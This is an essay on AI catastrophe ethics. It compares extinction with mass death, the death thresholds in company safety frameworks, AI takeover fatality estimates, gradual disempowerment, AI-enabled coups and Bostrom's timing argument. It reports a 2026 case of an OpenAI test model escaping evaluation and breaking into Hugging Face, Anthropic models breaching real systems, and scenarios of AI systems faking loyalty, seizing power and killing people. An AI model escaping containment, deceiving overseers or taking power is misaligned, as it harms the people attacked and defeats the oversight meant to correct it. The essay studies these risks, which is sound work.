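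A low threshold needn't mean much concern about small events, either. If the pattern in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's attack data held from 50 deaths up to 8 billion, attacks that killed fewer than a million people would account for only about 1% of the expected deaths. Someone who counted only the lives of people alive today could set the threshold at 50 deaths and still worry almost entirely about attacks that killed at least a million. The extrapolation is rough, but even if the 1% figure is well off, most of the expected harm may lie far above the threshold.

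The three explanations fit different rules. Concern about the smaller harm itself explains OpenAI's High level for biology, while the thresholds for sabotage and AI research are meant to give early warning. SB 53 probably uses a threshold of 50 deaths mainly to make the law workable. A person could support any of these rules without believing that a recoverable catastrophe is nearly as bad as extinction.

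### Did the attacks of 2026 change the definitions?

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. These were the first widely reported cases of leading companies' AI agents escaping a test and attacking someone outside it, so they could have led the companies to rethink what counts as catastrophic.

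On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

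OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was on hold for longer. OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. The company had changed its training within weeks because of a capability threshold and an incident in which nobody died.

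On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the reason was that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the attack and the Astra results had made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI did not see the changes only as a response to the attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments at other organisations.

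The changes OpenAI has described since then concern how it contains its models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole group of computers off from outside networks. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. It also monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools, and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

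These are substantial changes to OpenAI's threat model. Under Version 2, OpenAI mostly assessed whether a model would be safe to release, and required safeguards during development mainly at the Critical level. After July, it had to treat training and testing as dangerous in themselves. OpenAI had partly foreseen this in the 2025 framework, where it warned that a model able to get round sandboxing (running software in a sealed environment) could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The attack showed that OpenAI shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

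None of this changes the number of deaths that counts as severe harm. OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished revision, so it could still change the definition. If the new version restored existential risk or set a much lower death threshold for severe harm, that would be better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the new safeguards, which would reduce the risk of both small and very large disasters.

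Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face, so its wording can't be a response to the attack. Between April and July, Anthropic renamed the threshold for sabotage from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but left the central description unchanged. Its changelog lists only minor terminology changes for the version published in May.

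The attacks also show why a death toll is a poor trigger for precautions. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a company may do little damage the first time. Under SB 53, an escape from the developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Whether a particular escape qualifies depends on what else the agent might have done, which nobody can observe afterwards.

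### How much of the research is about extinction?

Kasirzadeh and her colleague Balint Gyevnar systematically reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety that had appeared by 1 November 2023, drawn from major computer science conferences, interdisciplinary journals and publications for safety engineers. Kasirzadeh reports that only "a very small fraction" dealt explicitly with extinction. The rest were largely about engineering problems and cybersecurity. Roughly two thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk.

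The number of peer-reviewed papers published each year had risen steadily since 2016. Most of them were about problems other than extinction, while public discussion in those years increasingly equated AI safety with preventing it. Kasirzadeh thinks that discussion was too narrow. She wants regulators to draw on aviation, medicine and other fields in which engineers have developed safety rules by learning from failures. She accepts that existential risk is a legitimate subject of research, and suggests that visible short-term benefits could help sustain long-term work on it.

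The review has several weaknesses as evidence about AI safety organisations. It covers peer-reviewed papers, while much of the writing on extinction appears in preprints, company reports and online forums. It also includes many authors who had no connection with the organisations that talk about extinction. And a paper can help prevent extinction without mentioning it. For example, a researcher who worries that AI will kill everyone might publish a method for detecting deception in a language model as a purely technical result, perhaps because reviewers would object to anything more speculative.

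The review ends before the company changes of 2025 and 2026, and one overall proportion can't show whether extinction was becoming a more or less common topic. A yearly count that included preprints and treated authors at safety organisations separately would be a much better test of whether their concerns had moved towards smaller catastrophes.

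## AI takeover that leaves people alive

AI companies list both loss of human control and weapons that could kill millions among the dangers they guard against. In the earlier cases, counting future generations mostly widened the gap between extinction and everything else. Here, counting them can make an AI takeover that leaves people alive worse than a weapon that kills millions, even if the weapon would be worse for people alive today.

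The table compares a permanent takeover that kills 10% of people with a pandemic that kills 2 billion and has a 1% chance of no recovery. With 8 billion people alive now and the same illustrative 1,000 billion future lives, the takeover's losses are 0.8 billion lives now and all 1,000 billion later. The pandemic's losses are the same as in the earlier example of a catastrophe that size. The table also includes takeovers with other death tolls.

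| Event | Loss counting people alive now (billions of lives) | Loss counting future lives too (billions of lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills 2 billion, 1% non-recovery probability | 2 | 12 |
| Permanent takeover that kills nobody | 0 | 1,000 |
| Permanent takeover that kills 10% | 0.8 | 1,000.8 |
| Permanent takeover that kills 50% | 4 | 1,004 |
| Permanent takeover that kills everyone | 8 | 1,008 |

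The pandemic is 2.5 times as bad as the takeover that kills 10% if only deaths among the living count, but the takeover is 83 times as bad if future lives count too. Counting future lives changes which is worse only when the takeover kills fewer than a quarter of people, because a takeover that kills more than that is worse either way.

For a longtermist, a permanent takeover that kills 8 billion people is less than 1% worse than one that kills nobody. The loss depends almost entirely on whether the takeover lasts. Even a takeover with a 99% chance of being temporary would have an expected loss close to the pandemic's.

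### What the example leaves out

The formula counts only deaths and ignores any harm to the 7.2 billion people who survive the takeover. If each of them lost a sixth of the value of their remaining life, the total would equal another 1.2 billion deaths, and the takeover would be as bad as the pandemic even for someone who counted only people alive today. The pandemic's survivors would suffer too, so the loss would have to be somewhat larger than a sixth for the two to be equally bad. Someone who thinks life without political freedom is much less worth living could therefore prioritise the takeover without giving any weight to future generations. But if the AI systems cured diseases and treated people well, the survivors might lose very little.

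The example also treats a future run by AI as worthless. If that future is instead worth some fraction of one run by people, a longtermist would rank the pandemic as worse only if they put the fraction at about 99% or higher. At 90%, the takeover still loses about 100 billion lives' worth of value, eight times as much as the pandemic. The fraction could also be negative if AI systems filled the future with suffering.

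In an online discussion about shifting priorities, one longtermist argued that AI safety is about who will guide the future rather than about preventing extinction, in the sense of Earth-originating life never reaching the stars. They reasoned that AI systems that displaced humanity would probably still spread to other stars, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth. They put the chance of anything before 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at under 1%, and the chance of something that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%.

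### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI say that an AI takeover would kill everyone. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they regard its arrival as almost certain doom. If they are right, a takeover would also mean extinction, so the choice of moral view makes little difference to how AI ranks among dangers.

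In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gave some reasons an AI would kill people. He argued that people are clever opponents who might build rival AIs, so leaving them alive would be a risk. They would have little to offer in trade, because a drone could do the same work without payment. Killing them would also free up resources, such as extra fuel for space probes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

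Ryan Greenblatt published a more detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems, those that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power, about 50% of people now alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He warns that the topic is very speculative and that he wrote the notes quickly.

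His definitions are broad. Death includes changing someone's mind so drastically, without consent, that they are effectively a different person. Extinction means that every human has died within 300 years because of the takeover. He divides the deaths among three causes:

| Cause | How many people it might kill | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by AI systems | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
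| AI systems that actively want to kill or transform people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |
| All causes | 50% of people on average | 25% |

An AI takeover could kill people because mass killing would make it more likely to succeed or help the AI systems keep power. Weaker systems might have to kill more people, since people would be harder for them to control. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people, for example if one of several rogue systems started a pandemic. But sparing people might help a system keep human allies for a while.

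AI systems that expand industry as fast as possible might kill people as a side effect, by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks everyone would then die unless the systems had some motive to keep people alive.

A very weak motive could be enough for AI systems to spare people, because doing so would use only a tiny share of the resources they expect to control in space. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay the systems' expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, which would lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might use about a trillionth. He thinks a system with a weak motive might still destroy the biosphere and keep the survivors in a shelter.

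Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. They might acquire some concern for people in training, or other powerful beings who care about people, such as aliens, might reward them for sparing us. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The systems might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, or several of them might be racing one another and unable to agree on a limit. They might also never get round to such a minor goal, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. Greenblatt then raises the chance of survival a little, because the motive might be strong or the AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

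### Replies to the estimates

One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought that training an AI to care about people themselves, and not some distorted substitute, would require alignment work to go very well, and that if it did, there would probably be no takeover. Using 15% instead of 85% in Greenblatt's calculation cuts the chance that the AI cares a little, and that this is enough to keep people alive, from about 70% to 12%. Most of the gap between his estimate and near-certain extinction therefore depends on this one guess.

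Another reader expected AI to kill either very few people or almost everyone. The reader argued that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, so the AI systems would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. The reader compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. An AI system able to defeat humanity might also soon have far more destructive power than it needed to kill everyone.

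This reader gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The reader also expected 89% of people to die if AI took over. That figure appears to treat every outcome in the 63% as a case with no takeover. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, (29 + 4) ÷ 37 gives 89%. The calculation therefore leaves out a takeover with almost no deaths, which is the case where the two moral views disagree most.

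The longtermist who had argued that AI would still reach the stars put the chance that the human species survives past 2100, if it loses control to AI, at perhaps 80% or more. This participant expected that in most such cases people would feel "pretty fine with it".

These disagreements matter much more on the present-generation count than on the longtermist one. On the present-generation count, a takeover that killed 25% of people would mean 2 billion deaths and one that killed 90% would mean 7.2 billion, a factor of 3.6. On the longtermist count, the losses are 1,002 billion and 1,007 billion. Greenblatt says that, on typical worldviews, the difference between 25% and 90% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. He adds that a takeover with survivors would probably still make the long-run future much less good, a longtermist reason that explains why the death toll matters so little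 to his conclusion. Someone choosing between AI and pandemic work for the sake of people alive today would have more reason to find out which percentage is right.

However, if a takeover killed 50% of people, which is Greenblatt's average, it would kill twice as many as the pandemic in the example. It would then also be worse on the present-generation view, unless it was less than half as likely as the pandemic.

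### Losing control gradually

An AI takeover could happen without a sudden attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever plotted to seize power.

They start from the fact that economies and governments need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and people mostly have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, since they can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow the regime.

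If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, these ties weaken. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure in military and economic competition. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and often respond less to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, with an automated police force, would have even less reason to respond to its citizens.

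Attempts to solve the problem in one area may move it to another. If a government supported people who had lost their jobs, for example, they would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. AI companies might also use their profits to influence politics and culture, making it harder to agree on limits.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may still be rich and have low crime and good public services, but their votes and spending have less and less effect on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities, or a state that sees them as a nuisance takes away their basic freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

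Their main justification is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe and an "irrecoverable loss of potential". Even if the quality of life never fell below today's level, they write, people would lose the ability to direct economic resources towards their own ends, which would be an enormous loss of human potential. They cite Ord on this point, and their threat model is a new route to the kind of permanent dystopia he had warned about.

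The absolute form would also matter on the present-generation view if it came soon, because it would impoverish or kill people alive today. The relative form, which is close to the takeover in the table that kills nobody, would matter much less on that view, unless control over one's society is valuable in itself.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If mass unemployment or political conflict slowed AI development, people might have time to regain control, so the loss might not be permanent. But even a 10% chance that it is permanent would mean an expected 100 billion lives lost on the longtermist count, still eight times the toll of the pandemic.

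### AI-enabled coups

AI systems might also help a few people take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They focus on systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Unlike an AI takeover as defined here, a coup could leave a very small number of humans in control.

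Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A head of state whose robot soldiers and AI officials were personally loyal would not need human ones. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail too, because AI systems could replace the people taking part.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to later ones. Armed forces might eventually buy systems that had passed every security test but would still take part in a coup. Finally, a small group could keep the most capable AI systems to itself and use them to design weapons or break into military systems. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, since some past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

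A coup of this kind could kill very few people. Davidson and colleagues object to it first because it would be illegitimate and concentrate power to an extreme degree. They also fear that it could lead to atrocities, that a coup in the leading AI country could give its leaders control of the rest of the world, and that AI systems could keep those leaders in power indefinitely. They conclude that preventing such a coup should be a priority for "anyone committed to defending democracy and freedom".

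This case is less distinctly longtermist than the one for gradual disempowerment. Atrocities and the loss of democracy would harm people alive today, and the paper's list of reasons doesn't include future generations. But indefinite rule would matter far more to a longtermist, because most of the people who would live under it haven't been born yet. If we count only people alive today, a bloodless coup that gained control of the whole world would have to reduce the value of the remaining life of each of the 8 billion by a quarter to be as bad as 2 billion deaths.

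Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup could also turn into an AI takeover, because the plotters might rely on systems that only pretend to be loyal and later seize power. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* thought that a coup attempt would make such a takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems with power and could not easily use other people to restrain those systems.

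### How many people work on these threats?

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, ranks both loss of control over AI and the use of AI to concentrate power among the most pressing problems in the world. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens on many other risks.

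80,000 Hours gives cautious advice on the newer threats. Its *Extreme power concentration* calls for much more effort but suggests that most people should bear the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. Its *Gradual disempowerment* says that people disagree about how serious the problem is and that it's unclear what anyone could do about it, but that more people should still try to find out.

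Researchers also disagree about where the danger comes from. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the power concentration profile, reports that some people worry most about the head of an AI company seizing power, while others worry more about a head of state. It says that nobody yet understands how deliberate power grabs compare with gradual disempowerment. This matters for recruiting and funding because work on one often doesn't address the other.

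It is unclear how much money either threat has attracted. The longtermist quoted above estimated that effective altruists devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentrations of human power, which is consistent with the figures of 1,000 people and tens of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors affiliated with seven organisations, including universities in Prague, Montreal and Toronto and a British government research agency, but these affiliations don't show that any of the organisations has a permanent team on the problem.

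Interest may be growing faster than staff or money. The same longtermist surveyed 16 people at an Existential Security Summit and asked where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. Concentration of human power through AI came first, and misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. Biological risk came fifth. The two topics between them were AI's effects on people's ability to reason and coordinate, and how to govern the world after AI overtakes people.

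A group concerned mainly with deaths among people alive today would probably not have ranked biological risk so low. The ranking fits a longtermist view better, but 16 people who chose to answer a survey can't represent the field. The question also asked about one additional person, so respondents may have favoured problems that few people were working on.

### If only people alive today count

Longtermists disagree about how AI takeover compares with other disasters, but almost none would accept a large chance of extinction to get superintelligence a few years sooner. Someone who considers only the interests of people alive today might accept that risk.

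In an online exchange about the ethics of working at AI companies, one participant compared AI with tobacco, which kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill 8 billion. Another replied that extinction would be much worse than 8 billion deaths because many more people could live in the future. A third asked why that difference mattered, since 8 billion deaths would already seem to outweigh any lives that AI might save through better medicine.

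The second participant didn't think so, arguing that people who care only about the present generation should want to stop it from dying of old age, and that building AI might be their best chance. The exchange used a rough projection that 25% of people alive in 2025 will have died within 20 years, 49% within 30 and 86% within 50. If avoiding a 50% risk of extinction meant waiting 50 years, most of the people the delay was meant to protect would be dead before AI arrived.

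The two views differ widely on when a year's delay is worthwhile. About 62 million people die each year. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile on the present-generation count, but by only 0.006 points on the longtermist count.

Even someone who counts only people alive today need not want AI as soon as possible. One participant, who was very worried about AI, thought such a person should support heavy spending on safety and a delay of about ten years before anyone built wildly superhuman systems, though not the long pause that MIRI often discusses. The participant who had stressed the size of the future also favoured some slowing, on balance. Another suggested spending the industry's money directly on longevity research, which would carry almost no risk of extinction.

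People also disagreed about who counts as alive now. If AI kills everyone in 20 years, many of the victims will have been born after today. Someone might care about these victims, since killing a person seems worse than preventing a birth, but give no weight to people who would never be born. This view makes waiting somewhat more attractive than a strict present-generation view does, because people born during a delay would also benefit from a safer launch.

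Bostrom develops the argument for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone, then launching it increases life expectancy when

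$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40$$

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. This holds only if the survivors gain enough extra life to make up for the deaths. If half of humanity dies and the rest live for another 1,400 years, the average is 700 years, far above the 40 that people would ordinarily have left. But if the survivors get no new medicine and live only those 40 years, the average is 20, and the tolerable probability of misalignment is about 98.6%, only slightly above the original limit. A figure of 100% therefore depends both on how many people would survive and on whether an AI that took power against people's wishes would give them the benefits they built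 it for.

A more troubling implication, according to one critic, is that Bostrom's calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would surely refuse the second option. The two are also very different for a longtermist, because the first carries a 97% chance of losing the whole future, while the second leaves 240 million people who might rebuild. This is close to Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and extinction, applied to a choice that someone might actually face.

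Bostrom doesn't recommend launching immediately in every case, and he considers how long to wait if safety research reduces the danger over time. If the initial extinction risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, his simplest timing formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. The formula uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, roughly three times today's rate. Using today's rate would delay the launch until the risk fell to about 6%, though the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. In practice, he advises moving quickly until the technology is ready, then perhaps pausing briefly while researchers test the actual system.

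In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* analyses only one moral view, so it need not mark a change of heart for Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to establish the longtermist ranking. In the introduction to the forum version, he says he had also planned to cover existential risk from an impersonal standpoint, but left it out to keep the text from growing even longer. He emphasises that an overall verdict would need to consider other important factors. The defence of the narrower approach in the discussion of the paper is that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral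 parliament".

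## Public statements: extinction, mass death and what audiences respond to

Bostrom could say exactly whose lives he was counting, but people who draft open letters about AI seldom do, because they want signatures from people who would disagree about which lives to count. A shift towards reasons that concern people alive today might still show up as fewer mentions of future generations and more of mass death or the reader's own family. But the best-known text, from 2023, didn't mention future generations.

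### The 2023 sentence and its critics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety asked prominent people to sign its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Alan Robock also signed, although the nuclear winters he studies would leave billions of people alive. So did Kasirzadeh, who later argued that public discussion of AI safety focused too narrowly on extinction.

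In a preamble, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted experts to see how many others were worried. It didn't say why extinction would be bad, so signatories could have had different reasons for concern, such as eight billion deaths or the trillions of lives that would never begin.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that future AI systems "could pose a threat to human existence". He asked for as much effort as countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, and gave COVID-19 as an example of a danger the public had overlooked until it arrived. A longtermist who expects humanity to recover from pandemics and nuclear wars would think these comparisons understate how bad extinction would be. But the statement places AI risk "alongside"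 those risks without calling them equal, and nuclear war is an obvious comparison for anyone who wants governments to act.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied on the day of the press release in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, asking, "Why focus on extinction in particular?" They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the world already faced a pandemic, an imminent threat of nuclear war over Ukraine, and a changing climate. If the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. In that case, they argued, concentrated harms already under way, growing inequality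 and the loss of freedom should come first.

They also thought that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever damage people feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner. They suspected that the regulations industry leaders had proposed would entrench those leaders' power.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, most likely through flawed systems of limited intelligence, but considered extinction by a superintelligence extremely unlikely. They argued that before an AI system could do without people, it would need fully automated mines, power stations and chip factories, and that people could intervene at each step.

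Richards and colleagues mentioned future generations only to reject an argument based on them. They compared the supposed duty to guard against even a very unlikely extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. This is a good objection to arguments that assume an infinite loss, but the longtermist argument requires only a large finite one, so probability still matters. With 1,000 billion future lives at stake, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction has an expected loss of about 100,000 lives, fewer than tobacco kills in a week.

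Both groups of critics are outside the AI safety organisations, and both came closer than those organisations to ranking smaller harms above extinction, mainly because they thought extinction was unlikely or far off. Timing matters much more on the present-generation view, since an extinction a century from now would kill hardly anyone alive today. A longtermist would care nearly as much about that extinction as about an earlier one, although work done now might be less useful.

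### The later texts

Yudkowsky and Soares were more explicit in 2025, when they titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title implies that readers and everyone they know would die, which readers can find alarming without having a view about future generations. Because Yudkowsky and Soares think a takeover would kill everyone, they also have little need to say how bad a takeover that left survivors would be.

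In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement covering a broader range of concerns. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Extinction is not mentioned in the demand, only in the short introduction, which lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment; the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security; and finally "even potential human extinction".

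The order may have helped recruit an unusual coalition. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes several signatories, whose reasons differ widely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids". The statement later passed 71,000 signatures.

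The Institute also commissioned a poll, which found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, though some of those people may have had no opinion.

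In its better-known letter of March 2023, the Institute asked AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter centred on four rhetorical questions, according to a copy preserved by Longterm Wiki. They were about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "replace us", and "loss of control of our civilization". The 2025 list includes largely the same concerns but ends with extinction. If the Institute's emphasis changed between the two, it moved slightly towards extinction, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the Institute had shifted to present-generation reasons.

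The next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", didn't mention extinction, deaths, future generations or families. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

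The letter doesn't mention extinction, but its supporters may still have worried about it. The same blogger endorsed the letter and wrote that it increased his hope that "we will manage to not die". The signatories may have preferred to write about losing control because the term is broader and covers most of what a longtermist fears. The letter is also relevant to Lazar and colleagues' argument about urgency. In 2023 they could assume that dangerous systems were a long way off, but that is harder to assume when the companies building AI say that it may soon do their research, although they could be wrong.

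### Amodei and Rosenfeld

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 and has since written several long essays about AI's dangers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January 2026, opens with a film scene in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a later passage in which he warned of "casualties potentially in the millions or more". He therefore described dangers ranging from a species destroying itself to a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19.

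He also gave a reason for being careful with words. He thought some of the least sensible people had dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using off-putting language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Someone who thinks this might talk less about extinction to avoid a backlash, while fearing it just as much.

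In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down. He began by listing the risks of loss of control, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported a more specific warning that, within six to twelve months, misaligned AI agents might build persistent networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's framework also uses the phrase "hundreds of billions of dollars" for its damage threshold. Such damage would be well short of extinction, but the prediction is about the next year, and people who fear extinction later may well point to the smaller harms they expect first.

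An Anthropic researcher resigned that same week, saying there was a greater than 10% chance that "AI could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A departing researcher can be blunter than a chief executive who is preparing to sell shares to the public, so their different wording needn't reflect different moral views.

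Amodei did write about his father, who died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later, and about surviving a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explaining that he had started out as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. In both essays he used these memories to explain why he wants to build AI. These reasons concern people alive today, like those that pushed Bostrom's calculation towards an earlier launch, and Amodei weighs them against the risks.

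In April 2026, George Rosenfeld, who helps run Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks, wrote *A personal letter on transformative AI* to his family and friends. He told them that his team works mainly on dangers that might cause billions of deaths or be "similarly bad (or worse) in other ways". He listed engineered pandemics and other misuse of AI, extreme concentration of power, and an AI takeover that might disempower humanity or wipe it out. He recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book but called it over-confident, because he doesn't think a superintelligence would definitely kill everyone. For further reading, he recommended 80,000 Hours' separate pages on each of the three risks.

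Of the AI safety texts compared here, Rosenfeld's letter is the most explicit that a catastrophe with survivors can be a top concern, but it isn't clear evidence of a new view. In 2017, Zabel told an audience that the funder's biosecurity work was about events that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and she gave the long-term future as the reason. The phrase "similarly bad (or worse) in other ways" also has to cover a coup that kills few people, which is a much greater concern if future generations count.

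In the forum version of *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld says that he had worked on AI risk for a couple of years but had only felt "viscerally" in recent months that transformative AI was likely and might come very soon. He went home for Passover and realised that he had to say something. On this account, his expectations about timing had changed, and he does not mention a change in his moral view.

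| Text | Extinction | Other catastrophes | Future generations | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | The main subject | Pandemics and nuclear war, as comparisons | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Last in a list of concerns | Disempowerment, loss of control | No | No |
| Rosenfeld, April 2026 | Yes, as a worst case | Billions of deaths, lasting loss of power | No | The letter's first readers |
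| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | Loss of control | No | No |
| Amodei, opening of the September 2026 essay | No | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism | No | His father |

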